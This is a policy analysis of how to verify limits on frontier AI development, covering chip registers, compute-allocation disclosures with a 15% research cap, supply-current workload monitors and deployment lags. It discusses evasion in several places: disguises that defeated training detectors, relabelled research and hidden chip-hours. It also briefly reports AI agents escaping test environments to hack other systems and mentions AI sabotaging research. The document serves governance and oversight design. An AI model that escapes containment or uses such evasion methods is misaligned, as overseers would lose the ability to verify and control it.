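A site just below that size, with 10,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months and one of 10²⁴ in about three days. To exceed 10²⁴ in a year, a company would need only about 80 H100s and roughly 80 kilowatts of power. No satellite would detect a site that small. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the limit was lowered, finding hidden chips would be the first part of a compute agreement to fail.

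New chips are easier to track because only a few factories make them. If every chip were registered when TSMC made it, and owners had to update the register whenever they sold one, inspectors would only have to search for chips made before the agreement. As a last resort, governments could halt production at these factories.

The United States has some experience of tracking chips after a sale through its export controls. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that government records show cumulative shipments to a customer, not how many chips the customer has now. This is like having the run tickets for an oil lease without knowing how much oil is in the tanks. Some overseas data centres must keep inventories and report twice a year, but most buyers do not have to. Chips often pass through distributors and small resellers before they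 reach a user, and smugglers can forge the documents.

Inspectors can't rely on serial numbers alone. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the smugglers put replica servers in a data centre, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, so that inspectors would think the real ones were still there. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The dummy oil well in East Texas worked on the same principle. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment runs.

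Another suggestion is to ask an owner to send back a random sample of chips at short notice. If the owner has secretly sold 5% of its chips, a request for 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that it can't return. This is much cheaper than examining a whole data centre, although it interrupts the owner's work.

Software can check a chip's location more often. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can't make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server, provided nobody has extracted the key. A late reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a slow network or a smuggler could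 have delayed it. The method also can't track a chip that is switched off in a warehouse or on a ship.

Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. In 2025, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. If those chips were all as fast as H100s and worked together, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three weeks. The chips probably went to many buyers, so few could have worked together on one run. But smuggling that many chips every year would make a low global limit very hard to enforce.

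Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Chips in a run have to exchange results, so companies normally put them close together and connect them with fast cables. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer between exchanges, usually with some loss of efficiency. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each would have the same capacity as one 10,000-chip data centre, but each site would use only about one megawatt, far below the level that satellites can reliably detect. A register that counts chips would handle this better than a search for large buildings.

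### Compute and the five tests

FLOP is a well-defined unit once a regulator settles which operations count, but people confuse it with operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip or cluster. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington research institute CSIS, explains FLOPs this way, although the thresholds in the laws it compares are totals for a whole training run. A limit on speed would not limit the total, because a small cluster can stay under it and still complete a large run if it has enough time.

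Outsiders can see large data centres but not how much work the chips inside have done. Ansari describes proposals to build a meter into each chip. In one design, 10,000 small security circuits scattered across the chip would use up an allowance as it works, while taking up less than 1% of its area. H100s already contain counters that track operations, but they are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Even if chip companies had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, most chips would not have a secure meter until late 2031 at the earliest.

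Computing use is easiest to attribute when a developer rents its chips. The cloud provider already records chip-hours for billing. It wants to charge for every hour, and the customer doesn't want to pay for hours it didn't use, so their interests are opposed, like those of the buyer and seller of a tank of oil. A customer could divide its work among several providers, so a regulator would have to combine their records. A company that owns its data centres receives no bill for chip-hours and controls all the records, as Carlos Rafael did for his fish.

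A large stock of chips is difficult to hide, but misreporting what the chips are used for is easier, because the same chip can train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. To enforce a quota that covers only training, regulators would need some way to tell these uses apart. A quota on total compute would avoid this problem, but it would also restrict useful services that have little to do with developing more capable models.

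Compute's greatest weakness is that it measures harm poorly. The same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, and models can serve very different purposes: 10²⁵ operations might produce a weather model or one that helps people make biological weapons. Biden's order partly allowed for this by setting a threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Setting separate limits for different kinds of model would resemble the separate limits that eventually replaced the blue whale unit, but inspectors would then have to check what data a company was using as well as how many chips.

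## Training runs and research work as the quantities to limit

A barrel of oil is always 42 gallons, and a cod can be landed only once, but a training run has no natural beginning or end. During training, the company regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters, called a checkpoint. It can stop there and continue months later on other chips with other data, or start several new models from the same checkpoint. If the law limits a run to 10²⁶ FLOP, a company could train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, release it, and then train it further with another 8 × 10²⁵. The company has exceeded the limit by 60% if the two stages count as one run, but has complied if they count as separate runs.

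California's law would add the two together, because it counts later training of the same model. But that sum leaves out compute that shaped the model indirectly. When the EU was drafting its AI Act, pretraining took up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Since then, developers have begun to rely heavily on distillation, reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training material written by another model). These can use a lot of compute that the rules often don't count.

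One response is to set several limits. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* explains that the treaty also bans post-training, the later training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP need approval and oversight. The lower limit on post-training makes sense because the existing model has already had most of its training. But inspectors have to decide where pretraining stops, and the company has a reason to place that point as late as possible.

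In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist study companies that split or alter their workloads to stay outside a rule. They think cloud providers could probably detect this from information the providers can realistically collect. This would not cover companies that run their workloads in their own data centres.

### A limit per run and a limit on research

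Even a perfect count of large runs would miss much of the work that improves AI, because researchers test new methods in small experiments and use only the best ones in a full-sized run. Take a company with 20,000 H100s for research. At 40% utilisation, they perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations a year. Here is what the company might do under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP on each run, and under a limit of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on its research for the whole year:

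| Rule | Runs of 10²⁵ FLOP | Experiments of 10²³ FLOP | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each run | 2 | 2,300 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Limit on all research | 1 | 400 | 5 × 10²⁵ |

Under the limit on each run, the company can keep every chip busy all year. The limit on all research cuts its compute by 80%, which would roughly halve its rate of progress by Tadepalli's formula. Splitting a run into pieces doesn't help the company avoid the limit on all research, because the pieces add up to the same total.

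Another reason to limit research instead of training runs, according to Lifland (2026) in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, is that it would slow the build-up of unused methods while runs are on hold. He adds that a rule about runs wouldn't save inspectors much work, because they would still have to account for all of a company's chips to show that it isn't secretly training a forbidden model.

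### How a compute allocation disclosure works

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want each company to report how it divides its compute among uses, and they want an independent auditor to check the report. Dean and Larsen set out the steps for doing this.

The company first logs every job on its chips, recording the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it also logs the code and data. For jobs that run a finished model, it logs the model, the number of tokens processed and, unless the customer's terms rule out keeping one, a transcript. AI agents may start research jobs themselves, so the log links each job to the agent that launched it. An auditor could follow those links much as Texas officials followed tender numbers from a tank car back to a lease.

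Next, the company converts the hours to a common unit such as H100-hours, which can considerably change research's share of the total. If a company spends 50,000 H100 hours on research and 50,000 A100 hours serving customers, research accounts for half of its chip-hours. After conversion by peak speed, the customer work counts as 16,000 H100-hours and research makes up 76% of the total.

The company then has to decide which jobs advance capability. Dean and Larsen would count experiments on methods and data, the preparation of training data, the training of more capable models, and any internal use of models that supports this work. A project that improves both safety and capability would count as capability work. AI classifiers would sort the jobs with help from people. Dean and Larsen admit they can't define the boundary precisely, but they think this matters little as long as nobody can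 make large capability gains through work that isn't counted.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also accept a rough boundary. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research, and they largely ignore activities that use little compute. The simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does, but they make exceptions so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety research and outsiders keep access to the models. If narrow safety work or narrow product development proves too hard to judge, they would consider dropping the exception for it. That would make cheating harder, but companies would have to choose between safety and capability research under the same cap.

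The company must also estimate how much of its compute is idle, including spare chips, broken chips and new racks that haven't started work. This figure needs checking because a company could report busy chips as idle. If a company reported 15% of its compute as capability research and 7% as idle, but the idle share was also doing capability research, the true figure for research would be 22%.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks, together with the conversion ratios, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as non-capability work, with larger projects more likely to appear. If 10% of the compute in that class had gone to capability research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including some of it. If the share were 2%, the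 chance would be 45% for one report and 97% over six. Readers would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

The reports would at first be part of the safety framework that California requires. Dean and Larsen want to move them as soon as possible into financial disclosures, or another channel with real penalties for false statements. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check more carefully what their staff are doing.

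Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. Lifland divides this into two tasks: checking that the chips the auditor knows about did the work the company claims, and checking that the company isn't using other chips. Dean and Larsen think their basic procedure would be too weak to verify an actual slowdown, because companies would then have much more reason to cheat. They worry especially about research on outside computers and capability work labeled as something else, since a company could do either without explicitly lying. They would require companies to state explicitly that they do neither.

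### The 15% cap

Once auditors can verify the division, a regulator can limit one part of it. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with an invented company that moves compute from capability research to other uses:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
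| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company keeps all its chips working and could earn more from customers, so the limit costs it less than switching chips off would.

Dean and Larsen propose a tighter cap than the one in this example, at 15% from January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build more capable successors. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to prepare a lasting agreement.

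The 15% is a policy choice, and the delay depends on forecasts of AI progress with and without the cap. A simple calculation suggests that a year is plausible. Cutting capability research from 66% to 15% of compute reduces it by a factor of 4.4. If a company's total compute quadruples every year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, 15% of the larger total will match the old amount after about 13 months. The cap therefore delays each level of research compute by about that long. After that, research compute will exceed its old level unless the regulator keeps lowering the permitted share.

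Dean and Larsen's claim that auditing could hold the error to about 6% is also an estimate. It assumes safeguards beyond the basic procedure, and nobody has yet tested the auditing on a company that was trying to cheat. If a company hid research equal to 6% of all its compute, it could report spending 15% on research while using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allowed. By Tadepalli's formula, the extra compute would speed up its progress by about 16%. A regulator could accept that if the error really was so small. Dean and Larsen published their plan quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

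The size of the cap also depends on whose compute goes into the total. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own customers and share the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether the chips used for this should count as the developer's, partly because the developer may be unable to move them to research. If a company has 100 units of compute, a 15% cap allows 15 units for capability research. Adding 50 units of its partners' compute to the total would raise the limit to 22.5 units, even though the company's own chips hadn't changed.

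Some proposals would apply a limit only when research becomes dangerous. The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests identifying which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. Beyond a threshold, companies would have incentives to move compute and staff to other uses, such as new applications. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses a limit that depends on assessed risk. Unlike a flat cap, this would reward a company for choosing a safer method even if it were ten times less efficient. But risk assessment is subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could more easily misuse the rule.

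### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published some of the figures that a full disclosure would contain. It chose to measure compute allocation partly because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). EconoTimes interprets a second figure, about 12%, as the share used by AI-driven research. Anthropic also discussed reserving some compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents.

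Dean and Larsen's invented company likewise uses about 6% of its research compute for non-capability work, or 4 points out of 68. Non-capability work isn't identical to safety research, though, since some safety research also advances capability and would count against their cap.

A week is a short sample, and the result could differ considerably during a large training run. Anthropic also expects its figures to change if companies agree to slow down. If an inspector sampled only occasional weeks, a company could evade its limit in the others, as New England's fishing crews could on unobserved trips, so a continuous log would be better.

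Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing covers a longer period, but reports compute in dollars. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Spending is a rough guide to compute because the price of a chip-hour varies by contract and type of chip.

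### Checking the chips from outside

An auditor who has only the company's logs, like a fisheries officer who has only the skipper's logbook, must rely on self-reporting. Researchers have therefore looked for physical signs of what a chip is doing.

Electricity use is the crudest indicator of a training run. Ansari reports that training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A steady load like this suggests that many chips are working, but a climate simulation can produce one too.

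More detailed measurements can distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model. Ansari describes classifiers that recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports a new experiment and summarises two others from 2026, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari:

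| Experiment | What it measured | Result without disguises | Attempts to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers described by Ansari | Power, network and chip activity in data from MIT's Supercloud | 95% accuracy across ten model designs | No systematic test |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current drawn by an AI chip | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of model | Detection fell to 48–88% against one disguise; a second test restored it to at least 98% |
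| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from the chips themselves, on nine types | 98% accuracy | Detection fell to 43% against one disguise |
| Kimpson | Current drawn by one Nvidia H200 | At least 99.9% of training periods detected | Results held against five disguises, but none adapted to the detector |

The first three use classifiers that learned from examples of training, so their makers had to anticipate what cheating would look like. Kimpson instead taught a program to recognise only the work that the operator had declared: reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The program flagged anything that looked different. This is more robust because hidden training has to look like one of the declared activities, not just unlike training.

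The experiment used a current sensor clamped around a power cable, which the operator could not touch. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 jobs and analysed it in five-second periods. On the test day, the chip mostly ran a language model as if serving customers, but 188 training episodes interrupted this work, some lasting only about five seconds. The monitor detected them all, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

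One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at the rate it implies, a data centre with 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour, more than inspectors could manage. They could ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms on many chips at once, which would help them find a large training run but could miss a small experiment. Kimpson's model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters on one chip. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier compute example is about 2,400 times as big, and its chips have to exchange data constantly, so its electrical pattern may be different.

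The monitor's accuracy also depends on the recordings of permitted work it learned from. If these are incomplete, the alarm may sound constantly during legal work, which an inspector would notice. But with some incomplete or corrupted recordings, the monitor misses hidden training and stays silent during legal work, so nothing appears wrong. Inspectors can run known training to see whether the alarm sounds, although this doesn't reveal every such fault. Texas had a comparable problem when it let operators test their own wells, and here too the inspector should control the recording.

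Even a perfect training detector would miss much AI research. Reinforcement learning uses inference to generate a model's attempts at tasks, and running AI agents that write code for researchers is also inference. The power draw of this work could look much like that of serving customers, which a cap on capability research is supposed to leave alone.

### Recording what enters and leaves

To separate customers' requests from internal work, an inspector needs to know what the chips received and produced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The device would compute a hash of each piece of data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector would keep the hashes and the company would keep the data, so trade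 secrets and customers' messages would stay under the company's control.

Later, the inspector picks records at random. The company sends the underlying data to a secure facility, which checks it against the hashes and repeats the computation to see whether the declared job would have produced that data. The inspector never sees the data. If the company had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them, however much traffic the data centre handled.

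The device is still a design, so its accuracy has not been measured. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design assumes that guards or sensors already prevent anyone from adding a secret connection. AI computations are also difficult to repeat exactly, which leaves some room for false records.

The device would make it hard to get results out of the building, but it wouldn't prevent secret work inside. It would work better for training runs than for research. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes, while the lesson from an experiment may be a single sentence that a researcher can remember.

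Cankaya and colleagues build on a 2025 report by Baker and colleagues. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to be able to confirm that declared work is legal and accurately described, and to rule out both undeclared work on known chips and the use of unknown chips. The device is aimed at undeclared work on known chips. Also in 2025, Harack and colleagues proposed a "digital perimeter" around a data centre that would record its traffic in a similar way.

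Baker and colleagues concluded that governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI by combining six largely independent layers of checks. Some layers are in or attached to the chips, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Many of the tools did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. The experiments with supply current have begun to build and test such tools, but only on a laboratory scale.

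Ansari's ratings from April 2026 indicate roughly the order in which monitoring tools will become available. Inspectors can already use cloud billing records, and they can use classifiers if the customer cooperates. Classifiers that resist deliberate disguise need more engineering but no fundamental research, while meters inside chips are still years away. A compute cap that started in January 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on company logs, billing records and human auditors.

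### Reconciling chip-hours

In 1934, investigators compared what East Texas refineries were processing with what their wells could legally supply. An auditor can make a similar comparison with chips. A company that owns 100,000 H100s has 33.6 million chip-hours in a two-week reporting period. If its log adds up to 31.2 million, including idle time, 2.4 million hours are missing. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations in those hours, more than three times the draft treaty's limit for a training run.

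The electricity bill provides a second check. If the chips were busy during the missing hours, they would have used 2.4 million kilowatt-hours, at about a kilowatt per chip, including cooling. The auditor can also compare the log entries that the company assigns to customers with those customers' bills.

Missing chip-hours show that the log is incomplete but not what the chips were doing, just as the refinery figures couldn't identify particular wells. The evidence is also easier to lose than it was in Texas. An investigator can estimate roughly how much crude a refinery used by counting the gasoline and other products that left it. A finished model doesn't show how much experimentation went into it, and a failed experiment may leave only a log entry.

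### Research compute and the five tests

A regulator can't count training runs until it has decided which checkpoints, data and later training belong to each run, and lawyers would argue over every case. Research compute can be measured in H100-hours, and the total doesn't depend on how a company divides its jobs. But deciding which hours count as research would still be difficult, because two auditors could agree on every hour in the log and disagree about how many of those hours advanced capability.

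Chip inventories and electricity meters help outsiders estimate how much computing a company does in total. It is harder to find out how the company divides that computing between training runs and research work, because an auditor needs access to code, data and people inside the company.

Attribution works well for chips that one company owns and uses. It is harder when researchers use a competitor's model, because the competitor's log records the chips doing the work as serving a customer. Lifland notes that auditors would have to check for this, which would mean comparing several companies' records, as the Railroad Commission compared producers' reports with the pipelines' reports.

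The main weakness is that research can be relabelled. An independent checker at the dock could have recognised Carlos Rafael's mislabelled cod. But a project that studies how a model reasons may start as safety research and later become the basis of a better training method, and the researchers may not know in advance whether it will. Westover and Sheffield's preference for over-counting is therefore sensible, even though it would restrict some useful safety work.

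Research compute is a better proxy for the harm than the size of individual runs, because it includes the experiments that improve methods. But a cap on research compute is still an input limit, and effort creep would make the cap less effective as AI systems did more of the research.

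## Deployments as the quantity to limit

Research is hard to see from outside, so a regulator might prefer to limit what companies do with finished models. "Deployment" can mean three activities: releasing a model to the public, serving it to customers continuously, and using it inside the company, often before any release and sometimes without one.

### Public releases

Releases are easy to count because companies announce them and start charging for access. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the British research organisation GovAI, lists models that reached Europe late or not at all. It attributes nine of these cases mainly to causes other than regulation, such as a shortage of chips.

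A release, like a landing of fish, is visible and dated. But by the time it is counted, it is too late to prevent the training or fishing that came before. Suppose a regulator allows each company two releases a year. A company that trains six models could release the best two, much as a crew high-grades its catch by keeping the most valuable fish and throwing the rest overboard. The other four models would never be counted, and unlike the discarded fish, they would still be useful, because the company could put them to work on research.

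Companies already withhold strong models from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because it was so good at breaking into computers. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* explains that Anthropic gave selected technology companies access so that they could strengthen their defences first. Anyone setting a limit on releases would have to decide whether such restricted access counts as a release.

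Disclosures in November 2026 told outsiders more about unreleased models. OpenAI's chart of pretraining losses included one, and METR published a chart of Anthropic's internal models, dated by when most employees could use them. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* used METR's chart to compare Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September. The internal models led by an average of about 5 points on Anthropic's capability index. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year on Epoch's similar index, so the lead was equivalent to about four months of progress. If a regulator banned releases for a year and research continued at the same pace, the lead would grow to about 19 points.

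Brinton proposes letting companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Outsiders could then see which models were speeding up research, though he doesn't think the rule would slow progress enough on its own. The rule would also give a company a reason to release a dangerous model early, or to offer it at a price nobody would pay.

### Serving customers

A regulator could measure service in users, tokens or chip-hours. Users are a poor unit because one person may ask a single question while another runs a thousand agents. Tokens are little better because the computation needed to produce one depends on the model. A model that uses 400 billion parameters for each token needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to produce it, while a 20-billion-parameter model needs a twentieth of that. Chip-hours account for these differences, and an auditor can compare them with customers' bills.

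A cap on serving customers would mainly restrict useful work and leave more chips free for research. AI Futures Project instead suggests that companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. Auditors then wouldn't need to decide whether each safety project also advanced capability, because a company would have little reason to pass off valuable capability research as safety research if its rivals could read it.

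A minimum reverses the usual incentive, so companies would want to overreport their service instead of underreporting it. A company could sell tokens to its own subsidiary or give free users longer answers than they wanted. Paying customers would object to inflated bills, but free users have no bill to check.

### Use inside the company

Internal use leaves the fewest public traces. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that employees may work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Companies may also let internal models read private code and start training runs. When a public model misbehaves, users complain and journalists investigate, but outsiders may not know an internal model exists. Access logs can show which employees and agents used it, but the company controls those logs.

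Internal models are also difficult to count, because a company can adjust one continuously without issuing the version numbers that customers expect. California's and New York's laws both cover internal use and require quarterly summaries, but Kwon and Casper found that neither defines how "extensively" a company must use a model before some duties apply. Neither law provides for independent verification of the summaries.

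### Lags and freezes

A deployment lag requires a company to do its AI research with older models. AI Futures Project's best guess at a suitable lag is nine months. A freeze sets a capability level, such as an index score of 160, and bars the company from using any model above it for AI research. A freeze therefore depends on reliable capability scores, while the simplest kind of lag needs only a date.

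Amodei proposed that models with significantly greater capabilities be subject to a lag of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day lag as an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it could get longer.

Research continues during the wait, with the best model that employees may still use. Suppose a new model takes six months of work at today's speed, and each model doubles the speed of research once employees can use it. Here is when each model would be ready, in months from now:

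| Model | No wait | Two-month wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Second | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Third | 10.5 | 12.5 | 2 |
| Fourth | 11.3 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Fifth | 11.6 | 15 | 3.4 |

The wait has no effect on the first model and delays the second by only a month. It has more effect later, when two months is long enough for a company to develop a much better model.

More detailed simulations show the same pattern. Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how far a lag would push back three milestones:

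| Milestone | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can fully automate AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Gould and Bostock say the delay is short because the older model is only slightly behind the new one. At 14 index points a year, 60 days of progress is 2.3 points, less than the margin of error on Claude Fable 5's score.

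In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls a 14-day wait for each generation inadequate. He supposes that the dangerous stretch of self-improvement will take six more generations of Claude. The six waits would total 84 days, and research would continue during them.

### Checking a lag

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to date an internal model. The developer would send an auditor a hash, or short identifying code, for each checkpoint. Until a set number of days had passed, employees could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90.

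Developers could keep training a checkpoint during the wait, because banning this would encourage them to file fewer checkpoints for testing and let unused methods build up. The hash would prevent a company from filing an early checkpoint and then using a better one under the same date, but it can't reveal a model that the company never filed. Lifland argues that a lag is therefore no substitute for compute allocation disclosures, since a company could run the new model on unmonitored chips.

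A lag that covered only internal use would leave another gap, because if one company released a new model to customers at once, a rival's researchers could use it the same day. A uniform lag, which also delays the public release, would prevent this but make customers wait longer for useful products.

### Lags compared with research compute caps

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, November 2026) rates caps on research compute as "similarly good or slightly better". A cap slows experiments from the first day, whereas a lag has its main effect later. Lifland and Dean would ideally use both, but think the choice is close enough that advocates should back whichever policy governments or companies are more likely to accept.

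A severe cap could slow AI progress far more than a 60-day wait. *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* estimates that cutting a company's research compute by 90% would make rapid AI progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Progress that would otherwise take six months would take about three years. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula for research progress, which Tadepalli uses, the same cut would make progress only 2.8 times slower if labour stayed constant. Part of the difference arises because the simulation behind the higher estimate also reduces the compute for final training runs and for AI researchers.

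A long lag has an advantage that these figures don't include. AI Futures Project points out that the lag would delay when the AI systems doing research become capable enough to sabotage that research or to train their successors to share their own goals. A compute cap would let companies do research with their newest and most capable models, but on fewer chips.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would rather block internal deployment than reallocate compute. According to Lifland and Dean, he mostly has in mind a system in which the block would depend on a risk assessment of the model. Such a system could hold back a dangerous model without delaying a safe one, which neither a flat cap nor a fixed wait can do.

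Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to a system of this kind, in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Nobody yet knows how to make that case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve. Criminals or a hostile government could also steal new training methods from a company that never deployed a dangerous model. Such theft could happen under a lag too, but a lag requires far less judgement because it applies to safe and dangerous models alike. A lag is therefore easier to enforce than Hubinger's approach until auditors have better ways to assess risk.

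### How much of the research AI does

Public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI research, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges, so the best figures come from the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks that people gave them, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

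A success rate is a poor quantity to limit because it measures how well AI does its tasks, not how many it does. If researchers gave agents harder tasks, the rate could fall while agents did more of the work.

OpenAI also reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. This figure is closer to a measure of use, but it depends on prices that the company sets. If OpenAI halved its prices, the same work would count as $1,200.

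The spending figure does give an idea of how many chips a company would need to evade a lag. At $2 an hour, $2,400 pays for 1,200 H100-hours, or 50 chips running all day. The true number of chips is probably lower, because list prices normally include a profit. Twenty researchers secretly using a new model at that rate would need at most 1,000 chips, or 1% of a company's chips if it has 100,000. Dean and Larsen's 6% margin of error would be far too large to detect this use.

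Anthropic measures output instead. In June 2026 it reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code entering the main codebase, and that the real gain in productivity is unclear. An AI model may write 200 lines where a person would write 50, so a quota on lines of code would mainly encourage shorter programs.

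The compute used by AI-driven research would be a better starting point for a quota, because chip-hours don't depend on prices or programming style. Anthropic estimates that this was about 12% of its research compute. But chip-hours wouldn't measure how much the AI contributed, and METR and Tadepalli give very different estimates of that.

### The research exemption in the EU

The EU's AI Act may not cover some of companies' internal use of AI. Its duties generally begin when a company places a model on the market or puts an AI system into service. Putting a system into service includes a company's "own use", but the definition refers to use in the EU, and much of the leading companies' research takes place in California.

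Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market or enters service, though not testing in real-world conditions. Under the Act's preamble, a company's duties for a model shouldn't apply to some purely internal uses, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Kwon and Casper consider the exemption for scientific research narrow, but note that important boundaries remain untested.

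This became a practical dispute after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In October 2026 The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* described questions from the European Commission about how the companies contain and test their models. Some lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption covered such testing. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

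The lawyers' argument is most plausible for a model that a company is still testing in isolation. It is weaker once employees use the model for everyday work. Agents that reach another company's computers are also operating in the real world, though the developer could reply that it never planned a real-world test.

A quota would make any research exemption more valuable. The whaling convention let governments license whaling for science, and Japan relied on this after the International Whaling Commission halted commercial whaling in the 1980s. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic permits were not for scientific research. An AI company would have a stronger case, because using a model to develop its successor is research. But a lag restricts that use, so a broad research exemption would defeat the lag.

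### Applying the five tests

| Test | Public releases | Serving customers | Internal use for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined unit | Yes, once the rule says how much outside access counts | Chip-hours | Chip-hours, but auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Outsiders can observe it | Yes | Partly, through bills | Only with access to company records |
| Attributable to one holder | Yes | Usually, though cloud companies also serve other developers' models | Usually, unless researchers use a rival's model |
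| Hard to hide or relabel | A company can keep using an unreleased model | Paid use is hard to invent, free use less so | Easy to relabel as testing or product work |
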